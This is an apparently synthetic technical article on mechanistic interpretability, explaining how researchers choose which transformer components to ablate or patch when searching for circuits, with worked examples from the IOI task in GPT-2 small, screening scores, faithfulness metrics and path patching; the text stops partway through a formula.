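# Choosing which transformer components to ablate or patch when searching for circuits

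## Ablation, activation patching and the number of possible targets

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a neural network compute its output. Much of its evidence comes from two kinds of experiment on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In an ablation, a researcher replaces the activation of one part (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with an uninformative value and looks at how the model's answer changes. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run of the same model on a different input. Both give causal evidence because the researcher intervenes on the model instead of only observing it. But each experiment tests one part, and even a small language model has thousands, so researchers have to choose which ones to try first.

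### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for every token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position, and then every component in every layer adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as a recursion over layers. For a model with 12 layers it unrolls to

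h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

where h₀ is the embedding, a₁ is the summed output of the attention heads in layer 1, m₁ is the output of that layer's MLP, and so on. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before each block and that, for a fixed input, behaves almost like multiplication by a constant.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and each key gives a set of weights that sum to one. The head then sums the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream.

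An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ at each position separately, where h is the stream at that position and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the neurons. Sparse features are an alternative small unit. Researchers get them by training a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Heads, MLP layers, neurons and sparse features all count as components here because a researcher can overwrite any of them.

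After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives this sum. Each term covers only a component's direct contribution. A head in layer 3 also changes the input of everything in layers 4 to 12, and the sum doesn't show that influence separately.

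A circuit is the subset of components and connections that causes a given behaviour. Researchers usually treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output forms part of another's input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that most researchers do not claim that the circuit they report is the smallest one that would produce the behaviour.

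### Indirect object identification

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

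The metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences. That corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name, which the model preferred 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the older one only measures how often the correct name scores higher than the other name.

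Patching needs a second prompt that matches the first except in the detail under study. Changing one word is enough, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the logit difference, still Mary minus John, should turn negative. The original is called the clean prompt and the changed version the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues corrupted the prompt differently, using three unrelated names so that no name occurs twice and neither continuation is correct.

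The choice of prompts matters because patching can only find components that respond to the difference between them. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" finds components that track which name is the indirect object. Replacing it with a third name, such as "Alice", also finds components that detect whether any name is repeated. With either replacement, components that detect that the text is English or that a name should come next behave the same way on both prompts, so patching doesn't find them.

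### Replacing one activation

The simplest ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and they suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average activation as a constant offset. They instead replaced activations with their mean over the three-name sentences. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so a mean over those would have preserved the information they wanted to remove.

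Activation patching is more selective than ablation because it replaces an activation with a real one from a nearly identical prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over ablation in most situations, partly for this selectivity and partly because it tends to keep the model closer to states it reaches in normal use.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, define the measured effect in a form that carries over to most of the literature. Let x be the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted prompt, M the model and L the metric, here the logit difference. For a component n, the effect is

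I(n) = L(M(x | n ← n(x′))) − L(M(x))

The first term is the metric on the clean prompt with n set to its value on the corrupted prompt. The second is the metric on the clean prompt with nothing changed. If the clean logit difference is 3.5 and patching a head lowers it to 1.5, the measured effect of that head is −2. Kramár and colleagues average I(n) over many prompt pairs and rank components by the absolute value of the average.

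One patch therefore takes three forward passes, that is, three runs of the model from input to output:

1. a run on the clean prompt, which gives the baseline;
2. a run on the corrupted prompt, during which the researcher stores the activations;
3. a second run on the clean prompt, in which the researcher overwrites n with its stored value and the model recomputes everything that depends on it.

Activation patching can reuse the same clean and corrupted runs for every target, so a sweep over N targets takes N + 2 passes per prompt pair. Ablation needs no corrupted run, but mean ablation needs mean activations, usually computed in one pass over a reference dataset.

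Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, copying clean activations into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and call the version in the formula noising. Noising shows which activations the behaviour needs, while denoising shows which are enough to restore it, and the two can pick out different components. For either direction, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other metrics because it is roughly linear in the residual stream and cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. A probability can move by 1 or by 40 percentage points for the same change in a logit, depending on where it started. In a denoising run, however, a patch that merely damages the model can increase the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, and so look like an improvement.

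### Counting the targets

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, which makes 156 components. Each component has a separate activation at every token position, and researchers often want to know both whether a component matters and at which positions. The IOI prompt has 14 tokens, or 15 with the start token that many tools add. With the start token included, there are 156 × 15 = 2,340 possible targets.

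The connections, or edges, outnumber the components because the residual stream links every component directly to all those in later layers. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges if each head is treated as having a single input, and 32,491 if the query, key and value inputs are counted separately. Both totals include edges from the embedding and to the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 32,000 for the model, which fits the second count.

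Smaller units increase the number of possible targets further. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) lists 3,072 neurons per layer for GPT-2 small, or 36,864 in all. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, count 32 heads in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, or 1,024 in all. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, worked with 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size. At that width, Llama's 32 layers would have about 459,000 neurons. Sparse features are more numerous still. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 sparse autoencoders on the layers and sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. Even one of the smaller dictionaries per layer gives about a million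 features.

| What the researcher patches | Candidates | At each of 15 positions | Forward passes for 1,000 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, heads and MLP layers | 156 | 2,340 | 2.3 million |
| GPT-2 small, edges (not split by position) | 32,491 | – | 32 million |
| GPT-2 small, neurons | 36,864 | 552,960 | 553 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B, heads | 1,024 | 15,360 | 15 million |
| 8-billion-parameter model, neurons | about 459,000 | 6.9 million | 6.9 billion |
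| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse features (smaller dictionaries) | about 1 million | 15 million | 15 billion |

The last column is the product of targets and prompts, and it leaves out the two shared runs per pair. Researchers average over a dataset because the effect on one sentence may be a poor guide to the effect on the next, and each added prompt requires another run for every target. Longer prompts also add targets. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron targets in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

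For GPT-2 small at the level of heads, patching all 2,340 targets on a handful of prompts is practical without a shortcut. Patching every neuron in a larger model takes much longer. Zhang, Zheng and Wang report that 2,416 exact neuron patches in one layer of Gemma-2-9B took about 16 seconds on IOI, and 5,664 took about 22 seconds on a factual task. At those rates, patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer would take about 55 to 100 seconds per prompt, or 15 to 27 hours for a thousand prompts, and the other layers would add to that.

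Careful engineering reduces the computation needed, but only by a constant factor. A patch in layer 8 doesn't change layers 1 to 7, so a program can reuse their results and recompute only what comes after the patch. In *Cost Accounting for Reactive Computational Graphs*, Khemais (2026) finds that the saving for an exhaustive sweep approaches a factor of two when the work is even across layers.

### Sets of components

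The number of passes grows linearly with the number of targets, but the number of possible sets of components grows exponentially. Each component is either in a set or out of it, so N components form 2ᴺ sets. Adding one component doubles that number, and doubling the number of components squares it. The 156 components of GPT-2 small form 12,090 pairs, 620,620 triples and about 9 × 10⁴⁶ sets of all sizes.

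*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the search space for circuits as possibly combinatorial, since any subnetwork might be the circuit. Researchers can't measure each component once and sum the results to get the effect of a set, because later components depend on the outputs of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small stayed good at IOI when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but removing all the later MLP layers together left it unable to do the task.

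In practice, researchers search greedily. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes one version, which goes through the components one by one, deletes any whose removal keeps the circuit faithful to the full model, and repeats until no more can be deleted. With 156 components, this takes at most 12,246 tests of the remaining circuit, far fewer than 10⁴⁶. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, does something similar with edges, working backwards from the output and dropping every edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. The result of a greedy search can depend on the order of deletion, as it did in one of their experiments, and the search may discard backup components, which become active only once others are removed.

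### Exclude, score, test

Conmy and colleagues describe a three-step routine that most circuit studies had followed until then. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, then decide on a level of detail, then patch repeatedly to remove the parts of the model that the behaviour does not need. The third step takes the most compute, but there are ways to shorten it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to smaller ones only where the large ones show an effect. Kramár and colleagues rank all targets with an estimate that takes little compute, then run the actual patches, starting with the highest-ranked targets.

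The first is to exclude targets that cannot matter. If a target has the same activation on both prompts, patching it replaces a value with itself, so we know the effect is zero without running an experiment. In the IOI pair, this holds for every position before the second occurrence of a name, because GPT-2 computes the activations at each position only from that position and earlier ones.

The next step is to give each remaining target a screening score, which takes far less compute than one forward pass per target and is meant to be large where the measured effect is large. The best-known method is attribution patching, which estimates all patching effects at once from gradients. Other scores use the geometry of the residual stream, activation statistics or attention patterns.

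The last stage is to patch the highest-scoring targets exactly, until the budget runs out or the effects become too small to matter. Testing the top 100 of the 2,340 targets in GPT-2 small takes about 4% of the passes needed to test them all.

All of this assumes that few targets matter. That assumption has mostly looked sound for the circuits found so far. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads and covers 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position, and ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges for a task in which GPT-2 small has to pick a year later than a given one. But these are narrow tasks in a small model, and if a behaviour depended slightly on each of thousands of components, there would be no short list to test.

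A screening score also does more harm by ranking a target too low than by ranking it too high. Running the exact patch on a target that ranks too high wastes one forward pass and exposes the mistake, but researchers never patch a target that ranks too low, so nothing in the workflow reveals that it mattered.

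## How to test whether a screening score predicts causal effect

The only direct check on a screening score is to patch every target in a small model, such as the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, and compare the measured effects with the scores. The comparison needs a fixed set of measured effects, but those effects depend on how the researcher intervenes.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in any ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to replace a component's whole output or a single connection, what value to substitute, which token positions to change, whether to break the clean run or restore the corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven published studies it compares made all six choices in the same way.

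### The replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways an ablation can damage the output, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the prompt, and only this kind of damage shows that the model needed what the component computed. Spoofing adds false information, so that later components respond as if to a different prompt or receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

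To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation of a component n with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = arg minₐ E[ℓ(M(x | n ← a), M(x))]

Here ℓ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original output, and the average runs over the task's prompts. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean activation. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than a*, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses for single constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation (which uses the activation from a randomly chosen prompt) all use replacements that don't depend on the current prompt, so their effects are at least as large as that of a*. Li and Janson attribute the excess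 to spoofing.

One comparison of these methods used the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The reference was counterfactual patching, which swaps in activations from a matched prompt with random other names in place of the original ones.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this effect, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
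| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

A screening score that perfectly matched zero-ablation effects would have a rank correlation of only 0.59 with counterfactual-patching effects. By Li and Janson's argument, about nine tenths of a typical component's zero-ablation effect is spoofing.

If a component outputs the same vector on every prompt, its optimal-ablation effect is zero, however much the later layers depend on that vector. Patching also gives such a component zero effect, and this can change which components count as correct. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a small transformer. One program computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter x, and one edge in the compiled model carries only token positions. Positions are the same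 in every prompt, so patching this edge has no effect, but setting it to zero destroys information that the program uses. Conmy and colleagues had graded three search methods that used or approximated patching, but they counted such edges as part of the true circuit, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded the methods against the edges that matter under patching, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

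### Direction, metric and corrupted token

Suppose two heads carry the same information and the later layers need only one of them. Breaking either head in the clean run changes nothing, while restoring either one in the corrupted run brings back the correct answer. If the later layers need both heads, breaking one makes the answer wrong, and restoring only one changes nothing. A screening score can therefore predict the effects of breaking heads well and the effects of restoring them badly, or the reverse.

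In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) kept the direction of patching fixed and varied the other choices. They restored the output of one head at a time in corrupted IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over heads. They corrupted the second "John" by either swapping it for the other name or adding random noise to its embedding. With the probability of the correct name as the metric, swapping detected one of the three name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and three of the four heads that steer them. Noise detected none of the name movers and two of the steering heads. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every method detected all three name movers.

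They recommend swapping because noise seems to break the model's normal behaviour. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. Swapping the names reversed the roles but preserved this pattern, while adding noise made the name movers split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%.

The choice of metric can also cause patching to miss a component. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, so restoring them in the corrupted run should reduce that name's probability. But the probability averaged only 0.03 in that run, so no head could have an effect below −0.03. One of the two heads, head 10 in layer 11, had an effect of −0.022, which did not reach the detection threshold of −0.027. Patching detected both heads when the metric was the logit difference, which has no such floor.

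### Other prompts from the same task

All these experiments average over prompts, which may hide large differences between prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the highest-scoring 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts per task, using EAP-IG, a gradient-based estimate of patching effects. They then measured the share of these components that was also in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. Over six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, the median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP layers, but 3.9% for neurons.

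The first figure probably overstates how stable a ranking of heads would be, because MLP layers scored high on nearly everything and made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the selected components in the two Gemma 2 models. The experiment also tested the stability of estimated effects, which could be more or less stable than the true effects. Still, for neurons it matters a lot whether the researcher wants a ranking for one prompt or for the task.

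Rankings can also change with the sentence template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and searches each template separately. Averaging over templates could rank a component that matters a lot in one template below components that matter a little in all of them.

### Three measures of agreement

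Once the intervention, metric and prompts are fixed, there are several ways to compare a score with the measured effects. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete orderings. If n targets have no ties and d is the difference between a target's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rank correlation is 1 when the score and the measured effect put the targets in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Recall at k is the share of the k targets with the largest measured effects that the score also places in its top k. A random score over N targets has an expected recall of k/N, or about 4% for the top 100 of 2,340. Mean absolute error compares the values themselves, so it only makes sense for scores in the same units as the effect.

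These measures can disagree. Take eight targets and two scores, with all values as absolute changes in the logit difference:

| Target | Measured effect | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.28 |
| B | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| G | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| H | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
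| **Rank correlation** | | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| **Recall at 2** | | 100% | 50% |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Score Y is exact for seven of the eight targets and does better than Score X on two of the three measures. But a researcher who can run only two patches would use them on B and C and miss A, the most important target. Score X has the wrong scale and reverses the order of the six small effects, but it ranks A and B highest.

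For choosing what to patch, the most relevant of the three is recall at k, where k is the number of targets the researcher has the compute to patch. Rank correlation gives the order of targets with little effect as much weight as the order of those with large effects, and most targets in a real model have little effect. Mean absolute error has a similar problem, since scoring every target in the example as zero would give an error of 0.51, almost as good as score X. However, recall can also drop because of a harmless mistake. With k set to 100, it falls if a score swaps the targets with the 100th and 101st largest effects, even when those effects are nearly equal.

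Researchers also need to decide whether to compare signed or absolute values. Comparing absolute values ignores sign errors, such as when a head is predicted to help but actually hurts. That is fine for deciding what to patch, because patching reveals the sign, but not for building a circuit directly from the scores.

Noise in the measured effects also limits how high any of these numbers can go. A researcher can estimate this limit by measuring the effects separately on two halves of the prompts and comparing the results. If the two sets of effects have a rank correlation of only 0.6, a screening score whose rank correlation with the measured effects is also 0.6 may be about as good as the data can show.

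### Faithfulness curves and the MIB benchmark

Exact effects for every target are too expensive to compute in larger models, so many studies test the resulting circuit instead. They keep the highest-scoring components or edges, ablate or patch everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardised this test for four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

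f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

The value depends on the circuit's size, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They summarise the resulting curve in two numbers. With Cₖ for the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges,

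CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer. A curve that stayed at 1.5 for every circuit size would have a good CPR of 1.5 but a poor CMD of 0.5.

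CPR therefore suits researchers who want to find the components that help with a task, and CMD suits those who want a circuit that behaves like the model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding components with negative effects. When components are ranked by absolute value, those with negative effects enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness.

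Both integrals also give little weight to small circuits, because sizes up to 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the axis. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 50% of the edges and then improved linearly to full recovery at 100%, its CMD would be 0.75, which is about what Mueller and colleagues measured for random circuits (0.68 to 0.75). A researcher looking for a few dozen heads therefore needs the left end of the curve as well as the two totals.

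In 2025, three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods to a public competition that used the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner, since the best method depended on the metric. For example, on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, one team's method beat the standard version of EAP-IG on CPR (1.22 against 1.05) but did much worse on CMD (0.45 against 0.14).

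### Why a faithful circuit is weak evidence about individual effects

The benchmark includes exact patching of every edge, which measures each edge's effect directly on the prompts used. If faithfulness tested how well a method predicts individual effects, no estimate should beat exact patching. On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching does score slightly better than EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.02 against 0.03. But in Qwen-2.5, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, exact patching has a CMD of 0.49 and EAP-IG has 0.02. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit, and in that model exact patching separated true edges from false ones worse than chance.

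Part of the gap may be noise, because exact patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. They also point to a more fundamental reason, which is that exact patching measures each edge with all the others intact, while a circuit test removes thousands of edges together. When two heads carry the same information, breaking either one alone has no effect, yet a circuit that includes only one of them can be fully faithful.

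The way edges are selected from the scores also affects how good the circuit is. One of the competition teams started from EAP-IG scores, resampled the training prompts, and dropped edges whose score changed sign between samples. It then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges and chose edges by solving an optimisation problem instead of adding them greedily. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, its CPR was 2.39, compared with 2.08 for standard EAP-IG, but in Gemma-2-2B it was slightly lower, at 3.01 compared with 3.20.

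Many different circuits can also be equally faithful. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They grouped the copied tokens into bands by their frequency in the training data and ran each search three times, which gave 75 circuits. The edges differed between bands and between repeated runs, but a circuit found on one band generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. You therefore can't tell from high faithfulness alone which of the possible circuits a method has found.

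Faithfulness scores also depend on the details of the test. Wang and colleagues originally found that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable choices, some scores rose above 100% and others fell below zero. Even the order of averaging matters. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 138%. Makou and colleagues found an even larger distortion when the test kept every outgoing edge of a selected component instead of only the selected ones, which raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

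### Controls

Ablating almost any component does some damage, so the effect of ablating the selected components needs a baseline. The simplest is the effect of ablating random sets of the same size, drawn many times. But random heads come from all layers, and some layers have large effects on any task, as the first MLP layer does in GPT-2. A score that favoured such layers would beat random sets even if it contained no information about individual heads. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones removes this advantage. Li and Subramani match their random sets by component type, because a random set with heads in place of MLP layers would be too easy to beat.

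Selection and testing should also use different prompts. Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has any effect and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The head with the largest measured effect will still measure around 0.13, but it would average zero on fresh prompts.

### A faulty ablation in GPT-2

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied these controls to GPT-2 small and also found that an existing program he or she was auditing ablated single heads incorrectly. The attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes them. Ablating a head requires zeroing its part of the vector before the multiplication. The program instead zeroed a slice of the result, which removed an arbitrary part of the mixture of all 12 heads.

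Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model sees four unrelated words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. A head's effect was the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. The effects from the faulty and corrected versions were almost uncorrelated (Pearson r = 0.057), and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. The faulty program ran without errors and returned a plausible list of heads, so a researcher who tested a screening score against its results could have rejected a good score.

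Huang chose log-probability because accuracy might not reflect a head's effect. The model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so a head could make it much less confident without changing its answer. On simple addition, the comparison task, it got 0% right, so accuracy could not fall.

With the corrected ablation, Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and tested them on 100 others. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets of prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.974. On the new prompts, the selected heads had a mean effect of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for heads randomly chosen from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412.

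The high correlation shows that 100 prompts were enough to rank heads on this task, but both halves came from the same template, so the ranking might change with another kind of copying. Huang also used only zero ablation, the method that agreed least with counterfactual patching in Li and Janson's comparison.

The evidence that the five heads were specific to copying was weaker. Ablating them hurt copying by 0.139 more than it hurt addition, but 7.8% of random draws would be expected to show a difference at least that large. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference fell to 0.056 and that share rose to 27.4%. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads passed this test.

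Li and Subramani found the same weakness in larger models. Ablating the heads and MLP layers that EAP-IG selected for a task reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those it selected for other tasks. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A score for heads and MLP layers can therefore predict measured effects well just by identifying generally important components. You can check for this by comparing the score with the measured effects on an unrelated task. If it predicts those equally well, it reflects general importance rather than importance to the particular behaviour.

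## Excluding targets by token position, layer and level of detail

Many of the 2,340 targets in GPT-2 small cannot affect the answer because of the order in which a transformer computes its activations, so a researcher can rule them out before running any patches. For the rest, patching large units first shows which parts of the model need a closer look.

### Exclusions that are exact

If two prompts first differ at token p, patching between them has no effect at tokens 1 to p − 1, because a left-to-right model has the same activations for both prompts at those positions. This excludes every target at those tokens from the search.

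In the last layer, a search can also exclude components at every position except the final one. No attention heads come after this layer to move information to the final position, so what its components write at other positions can't affect the answer.

With 13 of the 156 components in the last layer, the two rules together leave this many targets for a prompt of T tokens:

156(T − p + 1) − 13(T − p)

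If two 15-token IOI prompts first differ at token 10, six positions and 936 of the 2,340 targets remain. The last-layer rule removes 13 components at each of the first five of those positions, which leaves 871 targets, or 37% of the original number. In the sentence about Mary and John, the second "John" is token 11 if we count the start token, so 728 targets remain after both rules.

The number of targets excluded depends on where the corrupted prompt first differs from the original. Wang and colleagues changed all three names, so their prompts differ from the first name onwards. For the same sentence, that would leave 1,872 targets. The replacement names also need as many tokens as the originals so that later positions line up. Wang and colleagues ensured this by using only single-token names.

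The last-layer rule covers only what components write. A last-layer head at the final position still reads keys and values from earlier positions, so a researcher who patches those keys and values, or the residual stream entering the last layer, has to include the earlier positions. The rule also assumes that the metric uses only the final prediction. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) measured a small model's loss at every token of 300-token texts. The rule excludes nothing under that metric, because the prediction at every position counts.

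The rule about earlier tokens fails for zero and mean ablation, because both can change activations even where the two prompts are identical. For example, the prompts agree up to "Mary", the third token, so patching the output of the first MLP layer there would do nothing. Zeroing that output, however, changes the vector from which later heads copy the name. Mean ablation has no effect only where the activation already equals its mean. Wang and colleagues computed separate means for each sentence template, so in their setup mean ablation has no effect at the words before the first name. The last-layer rule still holds for ablation, since it depends only on the architecture. It removes 13 components at 14 positions, which leaves 2,158 targets.

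### From large units to small ones

The remaining targets could all matter, but they don't all need their own test. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend working from coarse to fine, starting with the residual stream, then moving to individual components and then to the paths between them.

Patching the residual stream at one layer and position replaces the sum of everything the model has written there so far. Covering six positions and 12 layers takes 72 patches per prompt pair. In the IOI circuit, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, and later heads at the final position read that information. Patching the stream at the second "John" should therefore have a large effect in early layers and a small one in late layers, and patching at the final position should show the reverse.

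This grid is most useful where the effect changes from one layer to the next. If patching the final position changes the logit difference by −0.1 before layer 8 and by −2.5 after it, at least one of the layer's 13 components added relevant information there, so those 13 are the next to patch. If ten combinations of layer and position show such a change, testing their components takes 130 more patches, for a total of 202 instead of 871. The saving is larger for neurons, because one patch of an MLP layer covers thousands of them.

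Unlike the exact exclusions, excluding a block because it had a small effect in a coarse test can be wrong, since two components inside it may push the answer in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues found such a pair in GPT-2 small, heads 10.0 and 10.7 (heads 0 and 7 of layer 10, counting from zero). Both attend to names from the final position, but 10.0 raises the logit of the name it attends to, while 10.7 lowers it. Patching the layer's whole attention output changes both heads at once, so it measures only their net effect. If the separate effects were −1.0 and +0.9, the net effect would be −0.1, and a researcher who ignored effects smaller than 0.2 in magnitude would miss both heads.

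Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, can detect some of these cases. If one head raises the logit for "Mary" and another raises the logit for "John" by the same amount, the logit difference stays the same, but the KL divergence changes because both names become more likely at the expense of other words. If the two heads write opposite vectors, they cancel in the residual stream, and no output metric can reveal them unless researchers patch some heads separately, even in blocks that look inactive.

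Coarse tests can also make the opposite error and flag a group whose members have little effect when tested one at a time. GPT-2's later MLP layers are one example on the IOI task.

### Paths between components

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of the component. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component A that might affect the output only through another component, B, or might affect it directly while B amplifies A's signal. Patching A and B one at a time gives the same results in both cases.

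Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to a chosen route from a sender to a receiver. To test whether one head affects another head's query, the researcher:

1. runs both prompts and stores the activations;
2. runs the clean prompt with the sender set to its corrupted value and all other heads held at their clean values, and records the query that the receiver now computes;
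3. runs the clean prompt again with the receiver's query set to the recorded value, and lets the model recompute everything after it.

The model recomputes its MLP layers in step 2, so the route may pass through MLPs but not through other heads. If the receiver is the final logits, step 2 already gives the result.

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and tested every head at the final position as a sender. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then used the name movers' queries as receivers, found the four heads that steer the name movers, and continued backwards from there. They skipped the name movers' keys because the correct name comes early in the sentence, so its key probably carries little information about the task. If only the second "John" differs between two prompts, the key at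 "Mary" is identical on both, so it carries no information about the change.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, points out that path patching alone only identifies important heads. Researchers need other evidence to work out what those heads do, and some use attention patterns to shorten the list of senders before patching.

Path patching comes last because there are so many paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show this with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input. Written out in full, the network computes

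f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

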